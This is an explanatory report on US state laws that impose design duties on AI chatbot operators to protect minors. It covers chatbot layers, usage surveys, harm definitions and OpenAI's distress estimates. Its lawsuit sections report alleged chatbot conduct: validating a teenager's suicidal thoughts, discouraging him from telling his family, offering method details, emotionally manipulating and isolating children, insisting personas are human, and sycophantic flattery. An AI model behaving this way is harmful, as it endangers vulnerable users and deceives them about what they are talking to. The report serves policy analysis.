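# Design obligations for AI chatbots to prevent mental-health harm and compulsive use

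## How chatbots came to carry safety duties

An AI chatbot is a computer program that composes replies to a person's messages in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, chatbots have become everyday products, and children use them for homework, for fun and sometimes to talk about their troubles. Several families have sued chatbot makers after teenagers' suicides. Lawmakers, led by those in New York and California, have responded with design obligations, which are legal duties governing how a company builds, configures or tests a chatbot. They apply to the operator, the company or person that makes the chatbot available to users, and most of them protect minors (people under 18).

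### The parts of a chatbot

A consumer chatbot has five layers, and a designer can change each one separately.

A chatbot's words come from a trained model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes how such a model is trained in its analysis *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Engineers give a network of adjustable connections an enormous body of text and train it to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one), slightly adjusting the strength of the connections after each wrong prediction. A second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant: people judge its answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The committee traces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of the facts, to this stage. People like to hear that they are right, so training on their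 preferences can produce this tendency.

The system prompt is text, normally hidden from the user, that the operator places before the conversation whenever the model runs. It can give the model a name, a manner and a list of things to avoid, so the same model can play a chemistry tutor in one app and a girlfriend in another. Some operators let users write part of the persona. On Character.AI, an app where people talk with invented or imitated personalities called Characters, users can create a Character by supplying a name, a description and a definition. The result still depends mainly on the company's programming and training data, according to allegations summarised by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

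Persistent memory is stored separately from the model, which by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Within a conversation, the app resends the earlier messages with each new one, so the chatbot can refer back to them. To carry anything into a later conversation, the operator has to save old chats, or notes drawn from them, and feed them in again. Adam's Law, a 2026 California statute (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), defines persistent memory as the "incorporation of prior conversations for use in future conversations". The definition excludes information that a chatbot needs to keep a child safe. This exclusion is reasonable because a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations cannot take account of what a user said about suicide last week.

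Classifiers are additional models, usually small, that estimate how likely a message is to belong to a category such as self-harm or sexual content. They can check what the user writes, what the main model is about to reply, or how a whole conversation is developing. Someone has to decide how high a score must be before the system acts, and what the system should then do, such as withhold the reply, show a crisis line, or alert a reviewer or a parent.

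The app around all this includes a sign-up screen, notifications, time limits and parental controls, and small details in it can matter a good deal. Character.AI shows an ellipsis while a Character is "typing", as a messaging app does for a human friend. Notifications can reopen a conversation that the user had finished. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training its chatbots to start conversations so that people would come back and keep using them.

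| Layer | What a designer can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Training data, instructions to the people who judge answers, what training rewards | Slow to change, with side effects in unrelated conversations |
| System prompt | Persona, tone, standing instructions | The model usually complies, without any guarantee |
| Persistent memory | Whether it is on, what it stores and for how long | Switching it off also removes useful context |
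| Classifiers | Categories, thresholds, the action that follows | Missed cases and false alarms |
| App | Notifications, session limits, age checks, parental controls | Governs access and time, with no grip on what a reply contains |

Rules for the app are the easiest to write and to check, because the app is ordinary software. A one-hour limit, for example, reliably ends a session after one hour. But a model instructed never to flatter a child may still do so, and an inspector can only estimate how often by sampling conversations.

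### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

Some products, such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, explicitly offer companionship. They market personas for friendship, romance, mentoring or therapy, often with a face and a voice. Character.AI users have made millions of bots, some imitating parents, girlfriends or therapists, according to a press account quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Companies offer general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, as tools for many tasks.

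The line between companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants is clearer in marketing than in use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counts ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companions too, since many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic. While testing GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, OpenAI saw users write lines such as "This is our last day together", and it called for further study of users' emotional bonds with the model. California's first companion-chatbot law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), therefore defines a companion chatbot as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over many interactions, however the company markets it.

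To explain why people confide in chatbots, the Assembly committee relies on research by Fraser and colleagues. Users report that a chatbot is always available, does not judge them, and spares them the social pressure of talking to someone who might think less of them. Fraser and colleagues add that users often know no person is there but still respond emotionally. That is a reason to expect only modest results from notices reminding users that they are talking to a machine.

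Assistants also become part of people's private lives through habit. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for algebra every evening already has it open when something goes wrong.

### How many minors use chatbots

The best current figures come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for child safety online, and its survey covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026. It found that 86% used AI in some form and 24% used it daily. Those headline numbers include the AI summaries that appear above search results. For chatbots alone the figure was 67%, and it rose with age:

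| Age | Use any AI | Have used a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 81% | 58% |
| 13 to 15 | 89% | 71% |
| 16 to 17 | 92% | 77% |

ChatGPT led by a wide margin: 40% named it as the AI they used most often.

Of the children who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is roughly a third of all children surveyed. A quarter of those who had talked to AI this way said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. But when children were asked whom they would turn to about a personal problem, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

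Among children who use AI, 45% of those who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings with it, compared with 31% of those who seldom or never felt lonely. Common Sense Media notes that one survey cannot show whether AI use makes children lonelier or lonely children seek out AI. One in five of the children who use AI said it would be hard to go a month without it, and among daily users 42% said so.

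The survey's question about chatbots gave ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude and Copilot as examples. These are all general-purpose assistants, so the survey is a poor guide to the use of companion apps. Figures for companion apps are older and do not agree. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (Common Sense Media, 2025) reports that nearly three in four teenagers aged 13 to 17 have used them and half use them regularly. The Assembly committee, drawing on a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, puts use at roughly half of teens, with 11% using them daily. Differences in what counts as a companion may explain part of the gap.

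### Three deaths and the features blamed for them

Three cases recur in nearly every legislative debate on the subject. The deaths in these cases are established, but most claims about the chatbots' role in them are the families' allegations.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google in October 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. The federal court's order of May 2025 describes the case in detail, but it had to take Garcia's allegations as true because the judge was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead. According to Garcia, the app was rated for ages 12 and over at the time. Sewell talked mainly with chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters and came to feel that he was in love with one. He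 withdrew to his room, left the school basketball team and paid for the premium version. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged final messages with the chatbot and died by suicide.

McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, within a year of starting to use chatbots. Her family's lawsuit also concerns Character.AI. They allege that over several months its chatbots manipulated her emotions, encouraged her to isolate herself and drew her into sexual conversations.

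Adam Raine's case involves a general-purpose assistant. Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, he started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and by late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety and numbness. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that its replies validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from telling his family, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a note. They say his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. A California court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists their suit among several in a petition for joint handling.

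OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that some of its safeguards might not take effect during longer conversations and said it was working on the problem, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. This admission concerns the product in general and does not establish whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Politicians have not always made this distinction. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, states as fact that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

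Garcia and the Raines sued over the products' design, so their suits identify specific features. Garcia's complaint focuses on the persona and describes Characters that stutter, say "Uhm" and, in many cases, insist they are real people when asked. In testimony to the US Senate in September 2025, Garcia (2025) also blamed memory, which she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The Raines blame memory too, along with human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a design that pushes users to continue the conversation, and availability at any hour.

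The family makes two more specific charges. The first is that ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm until May 2024, when OpenAI changed its written guidelines for model behaviour and instructed ChatGPT to give users room to feel heard and to stay in the conversation. The second concerns the classifiers. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI had the technology to block requests and used it for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The family also claims that OpenAI's systems were tracking Adam's decline. If both claims are right, the failure was in deciding how to respond to warnings rather than in detecting them.

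Both families describe a chatbot with memory and a human-like manner, although Character.AI was a role-play app and ChatGPT a homework helper. A rule limited to apps sold as companions would have covered Character.AI but not ChatGPT.

### What makes a duty a design obligation

Content moderation on social networks means finding and removing things that users have posted. A chatbot operator's own system writes each reply for a single reader, who has seen it before anyone could take it down. The law therefore has to address the training, persona, memory or missing filter that made the reply likely. A duty to run a filter is still a design obligation, even though the filter checks messages one at a time. The operator is responsible for having built and tested the filter properly, and may have met that duty even when a bad reply gets through.

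A liability lawsuit can succeed only after someone has been harmed, and the person suing must show that the product caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing to prove in a suicide case. A regulator enforcing a design obligation can find a breach before anyone is hurt. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue for prevention first, with lawsuits as a backstop, and Character.AI is a good example of why. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, while Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to its technology. A family that wins against a bankrupt company may collect little, and other companies can keep using the technology.

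The drawback of acting early is that lawmakers must pick measures before anyone knows which ones work. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill that became Adam's Law, calling it overly prescriptive and burdensome. Legislation and lawsuits can be used together. The Raines are asking the court to order safeguards as well as damages, and a statute can let a child sue over a breach of a design duty.

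### From the first laws to Adam's Law and S9051B

In 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, and promised to work on another the following year. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed a joint ballot measure, but halted it after child-safety groups and others criticised its content and the attempt to bypass the legislature. Adam's Law built on the framework that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had proposed.

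- **8 May 2025:** New York lawmakers pass a state budget containing the state's first companion-chatbot law, as WSKG (2025) reported the next day.
- **13 October 2025:** Newsom signs SB 243.
- **5 November 2025:** New York's first law takes effect, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 243 takes effect, the date given in the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from 'unregulated' AI chatbots* (2025).
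- **10 September 2026:** Newsom signs SB 1119, Adam's Law.
- **28 October 2026:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs a second and broader law, reported by Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, and identified as S9051B by LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.
- **1 January 2027:** S9051B takes effect.
- **1 July 2027:** Most duties under Adam's Law begin.

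## Defining the harms a chatbot must guard against

A law that only banned operators from harming children emotionally would be almost impossible to enforce. A nine-year-old who cries because a chatbot beat her at a word game has suffered emotional harm of a sort, and so has a teenager who has stopped eating. To distinguish these cases, a definition must specify the type of harm, how severe it must be, whose reaction counts, since children differ, and how the harm must be linked to the chatbot rather than to school, family or illness. Engineers need this definition before launch to know what to test for, and courts need it afterwards to apply the law.

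Lawmakers tend to name harms more freely in a bill's findings, which explain why they are legislating, than in the duties it imposes. The findings in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), an earlier version of that state's chatbot law, list emotional dependency, sexually explicit material and the reinforcement of thoughts of self-harm. Only the duties bind operators, and California and New York have worded theirs differently.

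### The four limbs of "covered harm"

The central definition in Adam's Law, in the statute text on GovBuddy, has four limbs. A covered harm is any of these, if a child's use of a companion chatbot causes it:

- physical or financial harm that someone could reasonably foresee;
- psychological or emotional harm that is foreseeable in the same way and also severe, judged by its effect on a "reasonable child";
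- a "highly offensive" invasion of privacy, where state or federal law already protects the right concerned;
- adverse discrimination that is already unlawful.

Physical harm only has to be foreseeable, but psychological harm must also be severe. A foreseeable minor injury therefore counts, while a month of low spirits probably doesn't.

The privacy and discrimination parts of the definition use thresholds from other laws. The first draft protected a user's "reasonable expectation of privacy" and listed grounds of discrimination such as race and disability. According to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), a business coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce wanted references to existing legal standards, which companies already know how to apply. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion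 chatbots* (2026) contains the rewritten text. The change gave operators certainty. These two parts give children no new privacy or equality rights, though operators now have to look for such problems in advance.

Earlier drafts required that the chatbot "proximately" cause the harm, which in law means through a reasonably direct connection. The signed law uses only the word "caused", which looks looser, although a court may well interpret it to require the same direct connection.

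The definition of covered harm matters mainly for the operator's own testing. An operator must evaluate each covered harm before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must take reasonable measures against the risks it identifies. A child who sues relies on other parts of the law, such as the crisis protocol or the rules on replies, and has to show "actual harm".

### The reasonable child

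Courts often judge conduct by imagining a reasonable person of ordinary care and sensitivity. Adam's Law applies the same test to a child's reaction, but "child" covers everyone under 18 and the law doesn't specify the imagined child's age. A story in which a beloved character dies might bore a 16-year-old and devastate a 7-year-old. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) reports that the business coalition called the test "nearly impossible to interpret or implement" because children vary so much in development and resilience. The coalition had assumed that the imagined child would match the real one in age and stage of development, which is a sensible reading but not one the law spells out.

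The test gives the least protection to children who are already unwell. Suppose a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that her friends probably find her tiring. Most 15-year-olds would be briefly annoyed, but one recovering from depression might be unable to leave her room for weeks. The psychological limb excludes suffering that would be severe only in an unusually fragile child, no matter how bad it is or how easily the operator could have foreseen it.

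She would be covered if she injured herself, because the physical limb has no reasonable-child condition. Oddly, then, the law covers a vulnerable child's distress once it causes physical harm but may disregard it until then. According to a press account quoted by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, J.F., a 17-year-old with autism, withdrew from his family, began injuring himself and lost 20 pounds within six months, during which he had been talking to Character.AI companions. If the chatbots caused all of it, the injuries and weight loss would fit the physical limb, but the withdrawal would have to pass the reasonable-child test.

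The draft that the Assembly committee considered in July 2026 would have helped define the harms, because it required operators to assess the "known vulnerabilities of children" and how risks differ between age groups. The signed law does not require either assessment.

Vulnerable children have some protection elsewhere in Adam's Law. Its rules on replies apply to any "child user", so a reply that encourages self-harm breaks them however resilient the child is. But a child suing over emotional harm must prove "serious emotional distress", which California's standard jury instructions describe as distress that an ordinary, reasonable person would be unable to cope with. If judges use that instruction, damages will again depend on how an ordinary person would cope.

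The Children's Advocacy Institute, based at the University of San Diego School of Law, objected to the severity threshold, arguing that California should not protect children only from severe harm. The best reply is that without a threshold, any sad conversation could violate the law, and the easiest way for companies to comply would be to bar minors. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing AB 1064 in 2025, warning that its broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors.

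New York's S9051B, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), forbids features that are "deceptive as to minors", including "credulous and unthinking" minors. Features are therefore judged by whether they would deceive the most easily fooled child. That works for deception, the only thing this test governs, because stopping the chatbot from pretending to be a person is a remedy that suits everyone. The test would be much harder to apply to emotional harm, since no single way of talking is safe for every depressed teenager.

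### Outcome, output and feature

The term "covered harm" defines the problem by outcome, because it describes an injury. A law can also define the problem by output (what the chatbot says) or by feature (what the product does). Adam's Law contains all three kinds of definition.

| Approach | Example from Adam's Law | What an inspector examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Severe psychological harm to a reasonable child | What happened to children, or probably will | Cause is hard to prove |
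| Output | Encouraging a child to self-harm | Samples of replies | Meaning depends on context |
| Feature | One-hour sessions, notifications off | The setting itself | Catches harmless use, misses harm in a short chat |

Defining harm by its outcome covers dangers that lawmakers didn't foresee, which a list of banned phrases can't do. But it leads to disputes over whether the chatbot caused the harm. New York's senators first tried to shift the burden of proof to the defendant. Their January draft, which has the same title as the final text (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)), applied when a user was harmed by their own act after a chatbot had encouraged it. The court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the defendant showed otherwise. The signed law has no such presumption and doesn't provide for private lawsuits.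 It abandons the outcome approach and lets the attorney general act without an injury, so there is no need to prove what caused one.

When a law defines harm by a chatbot's output, its scope depends heavily on the verb, because a dry factual answer may describe or facilitate self-harm without encouraging it. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against "encouraging" self-harm. Washington's law, as Mayer Brown (2026) summarises it, also covers content describing how to commit it. New York's list includes replies that "facilitate" suicide or disordered eating.

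Words of degree, such as "excessive", cause more trouble. One California draft prohibited "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined as validation that serves mainly to increase engagement and is likely to impair the user's autonomy. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called this too vague to comply with. The signed law instead targets "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Nobody has to prove why the chatbot flattered the child, but two people reading the same transcript could still disagree about whether the praise was excessive. New York's signed law goes further and prohibits "flattery or sycophancy" without any threshold, whereas its January draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. Under the signed version, a chatbot that praises a ten-year-old's ordinary poem could be in breach.

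Feature definitions are the easiest to check and the most likely to cover harmless products. The Business Council (2026) complained in a memo on a draft of New York's bill that the definitions would include homework tutors, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The January draft prohibited chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". The signed law drops that ban. It exempts tools for research or technical assistance only if they can't respond on any other topic, a condition few tutors built on a general model could meet.

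One of New York's feature rules could make children less safe. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life that the chatbot acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session, and it lacks California's exception for safety information. If a boy mentions suicide on Monday evening, the chatbot may not use that information when he talks to it on Tuesday.

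New York calls all twelve items on its list "features", although most of them describe things a chatbot says. Washington's "manipulative engagement techniques" also include both design features and things a chatbot says. IAPP's *A view from DC* lists romantic role-play and requests for gifts to keep the relationship going among them, and suggests that such laws try to determine "the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship". Psychologists have no agreed account of what makes such a relationship healthy.

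### Borrowing from clinics and criminal codes

Legislators can avoid inventing definitions by pointing to ones that doctors or prosecutors already use. How well this works depends on the harm.

| Harm | Clinical or criminal definition | Statutory wording |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal behaviour | Well established, with separate terms for thoughts, plans and attempts | "Suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", undefined |
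| Disordered eating | Settled for diagnosed disorders, loose for anything milder | California refers to clinical standards; New York gives no definition |
| Compulsive use | None for chatbots | Time limits and rules against discouraging breaks |
| Sexual exploitation | Detailed, but written for images, publications and human offenders | References to federal or state criminal law |

Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life, and it ranges from a passing wish not to wake up to persistent thoughts of suicide. Planning begins when the person works out how, when or where to do it. An attempt is an act that could cause injury, carried out with at least some intent to die, even if no injury follows. Clinicians treat self-harm without any wish to die as a separate category. These distinctions matter because most people who have suicidal thoughts never make an attempt, and someone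 who has a plan and intends to carry it out needs a much faster response than someone with a passing thought.

The statutes mostly don't distinguish between levels of suicide risk. SB 243, in the text reproduced by the law firm Sidley, requires a referral to crisis services when a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", so it treats a vague wish to die the same as a detailed plan. Adam's Law adds a higher level for a "credible and imminent threat", which roughly corresponds to a plan with intent, but it gives no criteria for recognising one. Another California bill, AB 1988, proposed a response to statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others, which would leave out a teenager who wishes she were dead but does not intend to act.

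A few states do refer operators to clinical practice. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), published before Adam's Law was signed, found only two such references among twelve state laws. Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. Oregon requires clinical best practices for the chatbot's response when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.

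To define disordered eating, Adam's Law relies on "widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines", a phrase that came from the Senate privacy committee's proposed amendments. The obvious standard is the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which sets criteria for anorexia nervosa, bulimia nervosa and binge-eating disorder. "Disordered eating" is a looser term that usually includes fasting, purging and rigid dieting that fall short of a diagnosis, and the manual has no separate criteria for it. Several of the manual's criteria, such as body weight or how often a behaviour has occurred over three months, cannot be observed in a chat. An operator would do better to write its own list of behaviours with a clinician's help and test against that. The signed text also has a comma before "as defined", so a court could apply the clinical test to everything in the list, including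 self-harm and alcohol.

Compulsive use has the weakest diagnostic basis of these harms. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, whose signs are loss of control, gaming taking priority over other activities, and continuing despite harm, normally over at least a year. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more research. Neither organisation recognises a chatbot equivalent, and researchers' scales for compulsive chatbot use don't establish a diagnosis. Adam's Law therefore sets a two-hour daily limit instead of defining the condition, and the limit applies equally to a child absorbed in a chemistry project and one who can't stop.

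Neither Adam's Law nor New York's list mentions delusions, so they count only under general terms such as psychological harm or flattery. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed psychiatrists' reports of "chatbot psychosis" and noted that no formal diagnosis exists.

Criminal law defines sexual content in much more detail, but its definitions fit chatbots badly. SB 243 uses the federal definition of sexually explicit conduct, which according to the law firm ZwillGen includes intercourse, masturbation, sexual abuse and explicit display of genitals. For known minors, SB 243 restricts only visual material showing such conduct and replies directly stating that the minor should engage in it. A chatbot that wrote a sex scene with a 13-year-old user could therefore comply with both rules. Adam's Law removes these rules, apparently from 1 January 2027, six months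 before its own replacement takes effect.

The replacement uses the California Penal Code's definition of "obscene matter," which is the test for material aimed at adults and exempts work with serious literary or artistic value. Adam's Law doesn't use California's separate test for material harmful to minors, though a ban on expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child covers some of what the adult test misses. New York cites a branch of the federal definition that Congress wrote for computer-generated images, then extends it to replies that "describe" such conduct. Courts will have to decide how a test for pictures applies to text.

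The Assembly committee defended California's list by arguing that the same words from a human adult to a child would probably bring criminal or civil liability. This comparison is a persuasive guide to what is unacceptable, but it is inadequate as a legal definition because crimes against children often depend on what the adult intended, and a chatbot has no intent for a prosecutor to prove.

### Three conversations

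Three invented conversations show how much the choice of approach matters. In the first, a 15-year-old wants help with a school essay on suicide in *Romeo and Juliet*, and the chatbot suggests themes and a structure. In the second, a 14-year-old who wants to be thin for a beach trip asks for an extreme diet, and the chatbot cheerfully writes a near-starvation plan. In the third, a 16-year-old spends four hours every night in a fantasy adventure in which the chatbot plays a loyal ship's captain. The story contains nothing sexual or violent, but she has started falling asleep in class.

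Under Adam's Law, they come out like this:

| Conversation | Outcome: covered harm | Output: rules on replies | Feature: default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on suicide | No foreseeable injury | No breach | No breach within the time limits |
| Extreme diet | Foreseeable physical harm | Probably a breach | No breach: the chat takes five minutes |
| Nightly role-play | Unclear: lost sleep now, perhaps worse later | Probably no breach, reply by reply | Breach if the session runs past one hour |

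Every approach permits the essay if the operator reads the rules correctly. A crude filter that reacts to the word "suicide" would still block it, though the law doesn't require it to. If the student adds that Juliet's reasons make sense to her, she may be expressing suicidal thoughts, and SB 243's duty to refer her to a crisis service could apply even though the conversation began as homework.

In the diet example, the operator might argue that its chatbot only answered a request and didn't encourage the diet. New York's use of the verb "facilitate" largely rules out that argument. But suppose the boy had mentioned the week before that he was being treated for an eating disorder. New York's memory rule would prevent the chatbot from taking that into account, so he would look like any other teenager wanting to lose weight.

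California's time limits are the only rules that clearly cover the role-play, and a parent can lift them. They also apply to each operator separately, so the girl could spend two hours with the captain and two more on a rival's app. New York has no time limit, but it prohibits replies suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human or alive. That rule would probably end the role-play with the captain in the first minute, but it would probably also prevent a history pupil from spending ten minutes interviewing a chatbot playing Cleopatra.

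## How common the harms are and whether chatbots cause them

Under Adam's Law, an injury is a covered harm only if a child's use of a chatbot caused it, and nobody has counted such injuries. Operators can more easily count users who show signs of distress while they chat. OpenAI published such estimates in October 2025, and researchers and journalists have relied on them since.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

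OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of ChatGPT users, and of messages, showing each of three signs in a given week. The last column below multiplies the user shares by 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that total earlier in the month of publication, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

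| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, since one person can show several signs.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asked outside mental-health experts to review its definitions, and ran a detection system over real traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis and warns that small changes in method could change them a lot. Accurate estimates are difficult because the signs are so rare. For example, if 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide, a system that finds 900 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 1,900 people,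 more than half of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it didn't publish the error rates with the estimates.

The suicide figure may also be too low, because the 0.15% covers only users who gave explicit signs of planning or intent. The message figure also includes hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan, but OpenAI did not say what share of users that broader measure would cover.

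People often misquote these numbers. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of psychiatric patients' use of chatbots, describes the 0.15% as users expressing suicidal ideation, a much wider category than the one OpenAI measured. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as helplines 9% of the time. That figure apparently comes from a test on which the model scored 91%. OpenAI had filled the test with unusually difficult conversations and said its error rates don't represent ordinary use.

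There are few newer figures. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but did not update the three shares. If the suicide share had stayed the same, it would have meant about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. Those figures measure only time spent, and an average can hide a few very heavy users. The 2025 estimates don't separate minors from adults, so they give no number for minors, the group that most of the new laws protect.

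Even a tiny share of nearly a billion users is a large number of people. In US government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with this many users will have many who are suicidal. Some of them tell the chatbot about their suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's estimate would be the same whether the chatbot then helped them, made no difference or made things worse.

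Most people correctly flagged as being at high risk of suicide do not die by it. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) quote the suicide-prevention pioneer Robert Litman, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years.

The estimates give a rough idea of how often a chatbot would need to use a crisis response protocol. The case for having one doesn't depend on what caused the distress.

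### Lawsuits and case reports

Unlike most other evidence, the lawsuits include the conversations themselves. The Raines' complaint describes what Adam wrote, what ChatGPT replied and how both changed over several months. But it offers no comparison with a similar boy who never opened the app, and lawyers write complaints to win. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often omit many of the factors in these cases. The point is fair, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it. California's courts have grouped a number of the ChatGPT cases into a single proceeding, where both sides can test the full record.

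The number of suicides among users can't show on its own whether chatbots cause them. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died at that rate, there would be roughly 1,500 suicides a week among people who had used it that week, even if it had no effect on anyone. The real figure will differ because users aren't a cross-section of humanity, but a death is still evidence against the product only if the person's chat messages contain signs that it contributed.

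Psychiatrists' case reports add a clinician's judgment and often a medical history. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors in a patient's deterioration, but not the primary cause. A lawsuit over the same patient might have described the chatbot's role quite differently.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 reports through a survey about mental-health harms linked to chatbots. Eleven mentioned suicidal ideation and four a death by suicide. Only 32.4% mentioned an earlier mental illness, while 44.9% involved a suspected first episode of a new one. The survey can't establish whether chatbots could make healthy people ill, because its reports came from people who already connected a chatbot with harm, and it can't show how often the same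 illness begins in people who don't use one. Some respondents may also have left out an earlier illness, or not known of it.

### Clinical records, surveys and cohort studies

Hospital records avoid some of this, because staff write them for treatment rather than for a study or a court. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. The words turned up in the notes of 126 patients. Two researchers read those notes and agreed that chatbot use appeared to have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. The notes of 32 patients described seemingly constructive uses, such as understanding symptoms or easing loneliness.

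Dividing 38 by 54,000 does not give a reliable estimate of risk, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and so will have missed cases, and some of the 38 might have got worse anyway. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research, believes the cases are "the tip of the iceberg", but he attributes part of their rise over time to staff becoming more aware of the technology. The researchers emphasise that the study does not establish a causal link.

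Surveys of young people give a better idea of how many seek help from chatbots. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, conducted in November 2025. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026), 19.2% of them had used a chatbot for mental-health advice. Of those users, 42.8% did so at least monthly, and 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful. An earlier national survey, described in Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025), put the share at about one in eight. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites higher estimates for other groups, roughly 25% to 50%, from German and British population surveys and from Americans who already used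 chatbots. These figures don't show whether the advice left users better or worse off.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a much larger survey of 20,847 people, did measure symptoms. After adjusting for social and demographic differences, it found that daily AI users reported more depressive symptoms than less frequent users. The difference was generally modest, but among people aged 45 to 64, daily users had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey included no minors, and it measured AI use and symptoms at only one point in time, so depression may have led to the AI use.

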